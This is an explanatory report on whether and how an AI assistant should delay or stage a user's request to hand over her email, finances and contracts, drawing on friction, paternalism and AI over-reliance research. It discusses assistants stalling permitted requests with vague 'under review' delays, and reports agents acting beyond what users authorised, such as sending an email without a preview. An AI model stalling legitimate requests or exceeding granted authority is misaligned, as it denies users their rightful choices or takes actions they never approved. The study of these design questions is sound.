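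The obvious reason to make Dana wait is to protect her from acting on impulse. Another is security, since someone who has picked up her phone might have sent a message at 11:40 at night. But confirming her identity takes a minute, so security can't justify a week's delay. Each reason justifies only the friction needed to address that risk, and a designer who combines several weak reasons may impose a delay that none of them would justify on its own.

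Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, focus more on how friction feels to the person who meets it. They divide the burden into learning costs (finding out what a service is and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort of meeting the requirements) and psychological costs (the emotions involved). Sunstein quotes a woman from their earlier book who went through Wisconsin's compulsory steps before an abortion: "I feel like a small child." A wait with no forms would impose almost no compliance costs on Dana, but she might still resent software that makes her wait and reconsider.

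Herd and Moynihan mainly discuss services that people want, would benefit from and have a legal right to. Lecture slides from MIT attribute to them the view that burdens on access to such services should be removed, and contrast it with the view that a well-chosen burden can improve a programme. Dana's case is closer to the ones Herd and Moynihan discuss, because her affairs are hers to hand over. But everyone who is eligible for a benefit should presumably get it, whereas some people who ask to hand over their affairs would be better off not doing so.

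Removing friction can also do harm. In *What is sludge?*, Newall (2022) wants the word to cover any technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards. He describes gambling sites that let customers choose a monthly deposit limit from a menu running up to £100,000. When the Behavioural Insights Team, originally a British government unit, replaced the menu with a blank box, the average limit fell by 40%. An assistant that invited Dana to set a payment limit and suggested £100,000 would make her decision worse without slowing her down.

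### Can a burden pick out the people who want something most?

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) defended friction in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, proposing that a benefit programme could use an "ordeal" to discourage people who don't much need the benefit. Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, quotes their definition of ordeals as "deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". A deadweight cost, such as time spent in a queue, benefits nobody in itself.

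Suppose a food parcel is worth £50 to a hungry person and £10 to a comfortable one, and queuing for it takes time that each of them values at £20. Only the hungry person queues. The queue still wastes £20 of her time, so it is worthwhile only if saving the parcel the comfortable person would have taken for somebody hungry is worth more than that. If queuing means missing a shift that would have paid her £60, the hungry person stays away too.

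In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested the idea with a cash transfer programme in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, the government automatically screened households with an asset test. In others, households had to apply in person before taking the same test. Recipients in the villages with applications were poorer, consuming about a fifth less per head, largely because better-off households didn't apply. But making the application somewhat more burdensome did not improve targeting further.

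Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite in the United States when they studied closures of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If 50 of every 100 applicants would have qualified before a closure, there would be 90 applicants and 42 successes after it. Some of the eight people who lost out may have applied without help and failed, rather than not applied at all. Either way, the closures disproportionately harmed people who should have qualified, and the effect was largest for those with little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

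A third case partly supports both sides. Shepard and Wagner (2025) studied people in Massachusetts who got health insurance only because the state enrolled them automatically. According to the American Economic Association, these people tended to be younger and healthier, as the theory predicts, but also to come from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. So the fact that friction deters someone doesn't prove that they have little at stake.

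The Indonesian ordeal worked because it was small and the people it discouraged had little to gain. Friction before delegation might not meet either condition. Handovers also don't need to be rationed, because Dana's doesn't prevent anyone else's. Screening out the users who want a handover least would help only if they are the ones making a mistake.

If the assistant required an hour of forms at 11:40 at night, it would probably screen out the wrong people. Dana wants the handover more than almost anyone, and the strength of that wish is one reason to doubt it. She might well complete the forms, while someone with a calm and sensible plan gave up and went to bed. A waiting period would instead test whether she still wants the handover later.

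A Korean study of divorce suggests that this kind of sorting can work. Sunstein cites Wie and Kim (2015), who found that a compulsory cooling-off period reduced divorces overall. Divorces fell among couples who blamed their personalities or money troubles, but not significantly among those who cited dishonesty, abuse or conflict with relatives. The wait seems to have deterred people whose reasons were more likely to change. But it also kept people in abusive marriages waiting, and the study can't show that the couples who stayed together were happier as a result.

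A wait also sorts people by how well they cope with waiting. Sunstein points out that requiring time and effort rather than money discriminates against people who are short of time, and that some ordeals screen out the people with the greatest need. A second freelancer, who has a tidy inbox and likes the idea of full delegation but doesn't really need it, might see the assistant's message a week later and tap "yes", while Dana would miss it among her 600 unread emails.

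A user who has decided to delegate would probably not expect to miss the confirmation step. Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone Believes in Redemption*, gave people 30 days to send in a form for a rebate. Participants put their chance of doing so at about 80%, but only 31% did. Neither reminders nor telling participants how few others had sent in the form changed the result. When the researchers removed the requirement to print and sign a page, about 54% sent it in. If the same holds for delegation, reducing confirmation to a single tap would help more of these users complete it than sending them a series of messages.

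### May an assistant delay a choice that isn't its own?

Making Dana wait for her own good is paternalism, and how objectionable it is depends on what the wait is for. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes hard paternalism, which overrides a choice that a competent adult has made freely and with the relevant facts, from soft paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A passer-by who has no time to warn him may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If he hears about the danger and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him.

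By this reasoning, the assistant may delay Dana's request to check that she isn't panicking and knows the assistant could accept a lower rate from a client, but it must not refuse if she still wants the handover once she is calm and informed. Chen and Schmidt also describe friction that interrupts habit without steering people towards a particular outcome. Such friction is easier to reconcile with Dana's authority over her own affairs than friction meant to hold her back.

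Soft paternalism permits less delay than it first appears to. If ten minutes of questions the next morning would settle whether Dana is calm and informed, soft paternalism doesn't justify the other six days of waiting.

Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, approach the problem through costs. They call a policy "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who would make a mistake while doing little or no harm to everyone else, and cooling-off periods are among their examples. Leaving aside its effect on companies' profits, such a policy is worthwhile if

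p × B > (1 − p) × C + I

where p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is the average benefit to them, C is the average cost to the others, and I is the cost per person of running the policy.

As an invented example, suppose that one handover in ten is mistaken and that a week's wait saves those users £300 each on average, including the ones it doesn't help. If the wait costs nothing to run, it breaks even when it costs each settled user about £33. Someone with nothing urgent to do might lose less than that. Dana, whose tax return is already late and who has a renewal due on Friday, could lose much more. But if the assistant prepares the return and deals with the renewal separately during the wait, the cost to settled users falls a great deal, while the saving for users who made a mistake hardly changes. The answer depends heavily on the share of handovers that are mistaken,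 which is unknown for delegation.

The formula also assumes that one user's gain can offset another's loss. If Dana is a settled user, she gets nothing in return for her £33. People seem to accept some such trade-offs in public programmes. In a pilot survey, Sunstein and Gosset (2020), in *Optimal Sludge?*, asked respondents about changes that would help eligible people get benefits but also let ineligible people receive them. The overwhelming majority were in favour, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high. By analogy, people might prefer to allow some mistaken handovers rather than turn away many users who want one. The analogy is loose, because a mistaken handover mainly harms the person who asked for it, whereas taxpayers pay for a mistaken benefit.

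A critic could reply that by making Dana wait a week, the assistant has already taken a decision from her. She had chosen to hand over her affairs immediately, and the assistant, or the company behind it, replaced her choice of timing with its own.

Human professionals do something similar. If a stranger asked an accountant at midnight to take over his bank accounts, she would probably insist on a meeting first, and few people would find that disrespectful. But the accountant is setting the terms of her own work, and her own reputation is at risk. An assistant has no comparable claim to choose its clients, so any such claim has to belong to its provider, whose interests may differ from Dana's.

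Postponing Dana's decision takes less from her than making it for her, because she can still decide later. That holds only if nothing important expires in the meantime. If the client's offer lapses on Friday while Dana is waiting, the assistant has in effect turned it down for her, and it can't claim that it only gave her time to think.

### Five tests for a delay

These arguments suggest some conditions that a wait should meet, starting with a stated reason. If the provider can't tell Dana what sort of mistake the wait is meant to catch, it shouldn't impose one. The reason also helps to set the length. Letting Dana decide when she's less tired justifies a wait of one night, and perhaps a second if she sleeps badly. If the reason is to let her see how the assistant writes to her clients, the provider should show her some drafts instead of making her wait.

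She also needs to know when the wait will end. Without a date, she can't plan around the delay or easily tell it from a refusal. Utah's 72-hour wait became eight days partly for lack of appointments. An assistant doesn't depend on appointments, so its provider would have little excuse for missing the date.

Taking authority back should be at least as easy as granting it. Sunstein cites an analysis by Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, of cases in which people tried to cancel subscriptions. Companies had at first refused nine in ten of the requests. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks whether people can leave an arrangement with AI "without hidden penalty", and argues that an opt-out which brings delay or worse service isn't a meaningful refusal. Dana should be able to stop the assistant immediately, in one step, and keep whatever help she had before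 the handover. If cancelling the new authority also switched off the spam filter she had used for a year, she would have a reason to put up with an arrangement she disliked.

The provider should not profit from the delay. The clearest violation would be selling a faster route, because Dana would be paying to remove an obstacle the provider had created. The provider could also profit by advertising other products to her during the week, or by using her confirmation as a defence when the assistant makes its own mistake. A provider that charges by use would ordinarily lose money while she waits, which makes its stated reason for the delay somewhat more believable.

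Finally, the provider should keep a record of who gives up. Sunstein proposes that institutions conduct regular "sludge audits", measuring the friction they impose and publishing or at least using the results. He wants the US government to review its paperwork periodically, choose the least burdensome method that achieves its purpose, and check that the benefits justify the burden. He also wants to know who bears that burden, because an acceptable average can hide serious hardship for people who are poor, old or disabled. For an assistant, the people to check for would include those who are ill, bereaved or, like Dana, badly behind with their work.

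### Auditing two versions of Dana's wait

Two hypothetical assistants both make Dana wait. The first replies that full access is "under review" and will follow shortly. The second explains that it can't take back a signed contract, so it will ask her at 10 a.m. on Thursday whether she still wants it to handle contracts. Until then, it will prepare her tax return and sort her inbox, and it asks which client needs an answer soonest.

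| Test | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "Under review" | Signed contracts are hard to undo, and she is asking late at night |
| Known end date | None | Thursday at 10 a.m., with one tap to confirm |
| Taking authority back | Through customer support, within five working days | One tap, effective immediately |
| Gain to the provider | Subscribers to a dearer plan skip the review | No paid shortcut, and no sales messages during the wait |
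| Record of who gives up | Counts only the users who complete the handover | Follows up users who don't confirm, and asks why |

The first assistant fails every test. Anyone who pays can skip the review, however tired they are, so it works poorly as a safety measure even if the provider describes it as one. The five days it takes to withdraw are worse, because the assistant could keep signing contracts after Dana had changed her mind.

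The design of the second wait seems reasonable, so evidence of how it works in practice matters more. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a broad handover and 700 confirm it. Two weeks later, the provider contacts the other 300 and learns that 120 no longer want the handover, while 180 still want it but missed the question or never got round to answering.

In this invented example, the wait stopped at most 120 mistaken handovers and blocked 180 that people still wanted. The 120 is a maximum because the wait itself may have discouraged some of those 120 people. Before shortening the wait, the provider should look at who the 180 people are. If most of them had hundreds of unread messages, they probably missed the question, and a shorter wait wouldn't fix that.

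The provider also needs to follow up with the 700 who went ahead, not only the people who gave up. If nearly all of the 700 are still content months later, they didn't need the wait, though it may have inconvenienced them little if the assistant was already doing their urgent work. If many regret the handover, the wait didn't prevent the mistakes it was meant to.

A delay can pass all five tests and still not be worthwhile. A provider could be open about its reasons, keep to its dates and make no money from the wait, yet hold up hundreds of people to prevent a mistake that hardly anyone was making. If the audit shows this, the provider should drop the delay.

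## Does added friction make people rely on AI more carefully?

Researchers have tested friction in AI tools directly, though apparently never on anything as large as Dana's handover. Most of them want to reduce over-reliance, where people accept an AI system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Relying on AI carefully means rejecting bad suggestions and keeping good ones, so a suspicious user who rejects some of both is relying on it less, but not carefully.

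### Thinking before seeing the answer

An early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement so that people think harder. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. The experiment showed pictures of meals to 199 people on Mechanical Turk, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

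In some versions of the task, participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In others, they had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Another version had no AI. Each participant tried two versions. The table shows how well they did at finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with friction |
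|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction helped when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all the questions, friction made almost no difference, apparently because participants did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without. On these rough figures, friction would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI was wrong about one time in five, and would lower accuracy if the AI was wrong less often.

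The result also depends on the measure. When participants had to choose the best replacement as well, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of friction, so it isn't clear whether the 30-second wait was better or worse than the others. Participants could study the picture and form their own view while they waited. Similarly, the assistant could ask Dana what rate she would accept from her client before showing her the reply it would send. But the study's message about processing the image was untrue, and a provider that copied it would be giving users a false reason for the delay.

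Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. On average, they did not like or trust these versions significantly less, but people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A provider that kept whichever version its users rated highest could therefore end up removing the friction that protected them.

Friction may help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding thought, the share who got the whole answer right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the difference between them may be smaller than those figures suggest. Enjoyment of demanding thought is a stable trait, so these results don't show how well friction works on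 someone who is exhausted.

A more recent experiment comes closer to delegation because it applied friction to an AI system's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third had to do both.

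The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. But participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, another sign that users' ratings are a poor guide to what protects them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two types of question may be ineffective or even harmful. So one pointed question about whether the assistant may accept a lower rate to keep a client might help Dana more than a long questionnaire.

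### Showing people what the agent decided for them

An agent has to fill gaps in its instructions, and its user may not notice how it filled them. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website, approves the purchase, and then has to pay a surcharge at the door.

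One way to prevent this is to show users the decisions that an agent has made without asking them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar that lists these decisions while the agent works and suggests other things to try. Sixteen people from a large technology company made either short videos or simple web tools, once with the panel and once without.

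Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. With the panel, the median rating for feeling involved in what the AI was doing rose from 3.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0. Some of that effort was wasted, as when one designer with no coding background saw algorithm decisions that she had been happy to leave to the agent. Dana would likewise want to know about the rates her assistant accepts, but probably not how it names her email folders.

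Sidecar gave people something useful to do during waits that already typically lasted a little over a minute, and it added no delay of its own. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether users deferred to the agent less, and the participants had little at stake in the tasks. Five of them said novelty was part of the panel's appeal.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, measured how much people defer to an AI data analyst. They asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the AI's results. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses based on different but defensible choices, with different results.

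The measure of deference, called weight of advice, is

(final belief − initial belief) / (AI's result − initial belief)

If someone starts at 10, sees the AI's result of 20 and ends at 16, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its result completely.

Showing the alternatives reduced this weight by 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. People spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing the results and rated the task 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale. Showing nine analyses instead of three may have reduced deference a little further, but the difference could easily be zero. Two-thirds of participants preferred the display with alternatives.

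This is a large effect for just over two minutes of extra reading, but the design of the comparison favoured the new display. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result, so people who relied on it were bound to be misled. Anyone who sees several conflicting results will presumably give less weight to each, whether or not they have thought harder. The questions also had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that people judged better, though their beliefs ended up closer to the middle of the results. The participants were novice analysts recruited mainly through one university, and some found the task confusing.

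Without help, only six participants named a specific alternative choice for the analysis when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked what they would try next. This finding may be more useful for Dana, who may be no better at guessing, during a week's wait, that the assistant might accept a lower rate.

### Better-informed people may delegate more

Relying on AI more carefully can mean delegating more to it. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use AI agents, every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. One researcher reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out its options and reasons. Another had become less willing to delegate long tasks after an agent's hidden decisions caused him trouble.

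In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people who could inspect and edit a diagram of the AI's interpretation likewise said they would delegate more, even after the analysis accounted for how much they trusted it. This exploratory result is based on only 28 people who saw the diagram, and the study measured what they intended to delegate rather than what they actually delegated.

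Greater willingness to delegate could reflect real understanding or false reassurance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, warns that plausible code and passing tests can persuade users not to look deeper. They remain responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge, and a final confirmation step does not solve this. If Dana watched the assistant draft replies for a week and then gave it more authority than she had first planned, that could be a success, depending on whether the drafts she saw included the kind of decision she might regret.

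### Regretting an action that went well

People can also regret delegating a task that the agent did correctly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use "delegation regret" for cases where the agent made no mistake but did more than the user would have authorized. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks included finding a tuition deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor.

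The email task worried students most. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but worried them less, perhaps because they could verify the answer. Although the email task included sending the message, students objected when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result a success. Evidently, they could want the result without agreeing to every step.

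Because only one task involved sending anything, the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of having a professor as the reader. The agent also used a test email account and made-up documents. Pochampally and colleagues identified regret from written comments, as it was not one of the seven ratings that students gave after each task. All of this happened within about 45 minutes, so the students had no time to live with the consequences.

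*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that people care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether the agent has permission. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

Dana's request makes this separation difficult because she has authorized many acts she never pictured. If the assistant accepts the lower rate and she is upset on Friday, she might regret handing over her contracts at all, or she might still want help with them but never have meant to let the assistant accept a lower rate. A wait could prevent the first kind of regret by giving her time to change her mind. It would do little about the second, which calls for specific limits or a preview.

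Asking her about every action would create other problems. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), OpenClaw users were content to set controls before the agent started or to review the outcome afterwards. One kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". They disliked having to approve steps they had already authorized, or getting requests where they couldn't answer them. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, also warn that people get used to excessive friction, which is a reason to add it when she grants the agent authority rather than at each action.

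### Interrupting a habit or resisting an impulse

These studies mostly address a different problem from Dana's. Chen and Schmidt divide "positive friction" into four kinds, according to whether it restrains or prompts action and whether it serves an existing goal or opens up new possibilities:

- Friction for self-control helps people resist an impulse. It includes waiting periods, time-outs and limits on access.
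- Friction that disrupts autopilot makes people notice what they are doing. Their examples include a dialog box that appears before someone quits an application, and deliberately awkward fonts that slow down reading.
- Friction that stimulates action gets people moving, as when someone signs a contract to keep a commitment.
- Friction that puts efficiency aside makes room for other benefits, such as conversation in a slow checkout lane.

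Chen and Schmidt do not test the model, which is a way of sorting ideas. It has no category for friction that only causes delay, as a waiting period would if Dana's panic didn't pass and she learned nothing new during it.

The same device can also serve different purposes. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment resembles a self-control device, but its purpose was to disrupt autopilot by giving people time to form their own answer. Most experiments on AI tools share this purpose because they involve people who accept suggestions without much thought. Dana isn't on autopilot at 11:40 at night. She wants the handover very badly, and a question that makes an inattentive user stop and think may not slow her down at all.

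### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested a delay before people gave an AI standing authority. Buçinca and colleagues added friction to single answers, Ghosh and colleagues to a plan and its draft, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues to finished analyses. The friction generally took minutes at most, in sessions that mostly lasted an hour or less. People may use a week-long wait quite differently from the wait of about 30 seconds in the meal experiment, or they may forget about the decision altogether.

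The experiments also differed in what they measured, which was whether people accepted an answer, how much effort they made or what they said they would delegate. None reports asking participants months later whether they regretted a handover. La Rosa and Beretta add that research on friction has mostly studied one person using one AI system in a narrow, controlled setting. Dana's case also involves clients and the tax office, who would keep writing to her during a wait, and some would want answers.

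### A trial that would fill the gap

Researchers could randomly assign people to no wait, a week's wait or a staged handover, and compare the groups three months later. The first difficulty is recruiting people like Dana. If researchers asked for her consent at 11:40 at night, the consent form would itself add friction, and she might refuse to join a study that could delay her.

It would be better to recruit people when they first sign up for an assistant and assign them to groups then. The assignment would take effect only if they later asked for broad delegation, so the people who asked should be similar across the three groups.

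When someone in any group asked to delegate broadly, the assistant would first give the same short account of what it would do with the authority. Otherwise, a benefit from better information could look like a benefit from waiting. People in the no-wait group would then hand over everything at once. In the waiting group, the assistant would help with urgent tasks for a week and then ask the user to confirm with one tap. In the staged group, it would start with limited authority, and the user would decide on each increase. A cap on payments would apply to everyone.

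The three months should be counted from the request, so that a delay doesn't also postpone the survey. The main outcomes would be regret, revocation and abandonment.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Ask everyone whether, knowing what they know now, they would make the same request | Some people will regret the delay instead, so the survey must ask about both |
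| Revocation | Record who withdrew authority, how much, when and why | People in the waiting and staged groups will have had less authority, or had it for less time |
| Abandonment | Record who never completed the handover, and ask whether they still want it | Some will have missed a message or switched to another assistant |

The comparison has to include everyone who asked for a handover, even if they dropped out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in the no-wait group regret the handover. In the waiting group, 600 of 1,000 confirm and 30 of them regret it. The wait has cut the regret rate among people who went ahead from 10% to 5% and spared about 70 people a mistake. But if 300 of the 400 people who never confirmed still want the handover, the wait has also kept them from getting it.

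The trial would need to be much larger than the experiments on AI tools. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regret from 10% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 720 people in each group, all of whom had asked for broad delegation. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 in each group. Only a provider with many users could recruit that many people. Because the provider has a stake in the answer, independent researchers should run the survey and publish the results.

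A fourth group, whose members would confirm their request after ten minutes instead of a week, could help explain any effect of the wait. If they abandoned the handover about as often as the waiting group and had as few regrets, most of the effect would come from making the decision a second time, and the week-long wait would be hard to justify.

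## How could authority be handed over in stages?

Some assistants can already do much of what Dana asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI released dots, always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities, such as watching a user's bills or chasing sales leads. Each has its own cloud computer and can work through any apps the user connects.

### How assistants get their authority today

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users to give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a dot starts with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot working unprompted can read connected sources and save private notes.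 Its research tools can't message other people, change content through connected apps or control a browser, and user rules can't override these limits.

OpenAI has sorted some of the powers its Dots personal agents can have by how much harm they can do. But read access is harder to reverse than it looks, because disconnecting an app stops new access without erasing what the dot has already saved from it. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that in December 2026, users still couldn't delete single memories and had to delete the whole dot to clear what it had retained.

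Nothing comparable slows the grant of authority itself. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* mentions no wait before a dot takes on a new area of someone's life, but it says that users approve every purchase through ChatGPT's payment feature, and that dots have become less likely to ask for permission a user has already given. Some of that permission may be old, because dots share app permissions with OpenAI's other products. Someone who connected her email to ChatGPT in the spring to find one receipt has already connected it for a dot. For large organizations, dots were off in September unless an administrator enabled them, but by December they were on by default.

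Cash App's Moneybot, which can buy shares or set up a savings plan, also adds friction to individual actions. AP (2025) reports that customers must confirm each movement of money, though often with one button or a "yes" in the chat. Traditional banks have been slower to offer such agents, partly because they worry about liability for mistaken purchases.

Most people seem to delegate far less than Dana. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack, Zyskowski and colleagues (2025) studied requests to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Productivity and learning made up 57% of the requests. Users mostly stuck to the same kinds of task in the short run, then drifted towards ones that take more thought. Each of these requests ended when the task did, so the study can't show how many people would grant standing authority. But it suggests that some users work up to harder tasks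 without being required to.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. They had apparently moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, although people who disliked the agent had presumably left by then, which would explain some of the difference. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise code because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It suits Dana's email less well because she would be interrupting after the message had been sent.

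### From one sentence to a list of powers

A staged handover begins by breaking Dana's request into separate powers. "Take over my email, bank accounts and client contracts" includes reading messages, sorting them, drafting replies, sending them, paying suppliers, adding new payees, negotiating rates and signing. Her instruction to stop asking is a separate item that affects all the others.

The assistant then sorts the list by how much each power covers and how easily she could undo the results. Some powers can be split into two steps. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives examples such as drafting a message without sending it, or holding a fare without buying the ticket. In each case, the first step saves most of the labour and avoids most of the risk, which comes from sending or buying.

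Everything easily reversible, such as sorting the inbox and drafting the tax return, can start on Tuesday night.

For each remaining power, Dana and the assistant should agree on what evidence she needs before it starts. They should do this early, because after two weeks of relief she may accept almost any record as good enough. The evidence also has to match the power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. Similarly, Dana can learn very little about how the assistant negotiates from a month of well-sorted email.

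A short clean record is also weaker than it feels. If the assistant makes n decisions without a serious mistake, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With 300 clean decisions, p is about 1%, compared with about 5% for 60 and 63% for three. These figures assume that the checked cases resemble the later ones and that Dana would recognize a mistake. Evidence often accumulates most slowly for the powers where it is most needed. Dana could check 60 routine emails in a few weeks, but a freelancer might see only three contract renewals in two months.

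When a stage ends, Dana has to make a fresh decision. If she doesn't answer, the assistant's authority stays the same. She should have the record in front of her when she decides, and "Keep things as they are" should be as easy to choose as "allow more".

The assistant's authority should also expire unless Dana renews it, because people forget some of the permissions they have given. But if it expired all at once, a supplier could go unpaid. It would be safer for the assistant to keep only the reversible part of an expired power, so that it goes back to preparing payments for Dana to approve.

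She must be able to stop everything immediately, whatever stage she has reached. India's central bank has proposed something similar for bank customers. Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* describes a "Stop Switch" that would block every outgoing payment a customer can initiate. Banks could impose a cooling-off period before restoring the service. Under the proposals, which were open for comment until December 2026, new customers' digital payment channels would also start switched off.

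The switch in the draft would not stop recurring payments that the customer had already set up, a gap that Dana's assistant should avoid. If her assistant had started a monthly subscription in week five, cutting off its access in week six wouldn't cancel the subscription. A proper stop would also cover payments and messages the assistant had scheduled.

### A boundary that tightens with the stakes

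Within each stage, the assistant still has to judge whether an action is allowed. Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions it may take without asking a "delegation envelope". In the simplest version of the envelope, an action falls inside only if it is what the user meant, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the user has the authority to allow it and has done so.

Because an assistant often can't be certain of these things, Armesto and Kolb also give a version that uses probabilities. The assistant may take action a without asking if

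P(all four checks hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. They suggest no values for the thresholds, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to sign the renewal at the lower rate. It is 98% sure that Dana meant contracts like this one, 97% sure that it has the client's latest terms, 99% sure that it is following the right procedure, and 95% sure that she has authorized it to accept a cut. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all four hold is

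0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89

| Action | Probability that it is authorized | Threshold | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to the client | 99% | 80% | Drafts it |
| Send a note saying that Dana will answer by Friday | 96% | 95% | Sends it |
| Sign the renewal at the lower rate | 89% | 99.5% | Asks Dana |

Even if Dana's midnight message granting blanket permission made the assistant completely certain of its authority, the last figure would rise only to 94%, because authority is just one of the four questions.

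The calculation is reliable only if the assistant's estimates are, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence. An assistant that rated every check at 99.9% would clear a 99.5% threshold and sign. For severe actions, a flat rule is safer, such as "never sign anything at a lower rate without asking". Armesto and Kolb use rules of this kind in a travel example, where the agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must otherwise ask.

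Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when combined. If Dana lets the assistant add payees and pay existing payees up to £200, it can pay anyone up to £200 by adding them as a payee first. It could also make fifty such payments in a day. Armesto and Kolb therefore want an additional test for sequences of actions, covering issues such as cumulative risk and whether one party may both prepare and approve a payment.

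They also show that making any of the four checks stricter can only shrink the envelope, provided the available actions stay the same. That condition matters for commercial assistants because their abilities change with each update. Dots gained a new way to pay for purchases between September and December, and a user writing a rule in October could not have mentioned it. New abilities should start outside the envelope until the user adds them.

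All of this is a proposal, with suggested benchmarks but no results. In practice, it helps Dana mostly by making somebody write the boundary down.

### Permissions with a start and an end

Dana shouldn't have to rely on the assistant to remember that it can't pay anyone until next month. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose treating delegation as a contract whose conditions a computer checks each time the agent tries to act. For example, a permission might expire in ten seconds or work only inside a company's network. They contrast this with OAuth, the common standard for letting one app act in another on a user's behalf. OAuth permissions can expire, but what they allow stays fixed once they're issued.

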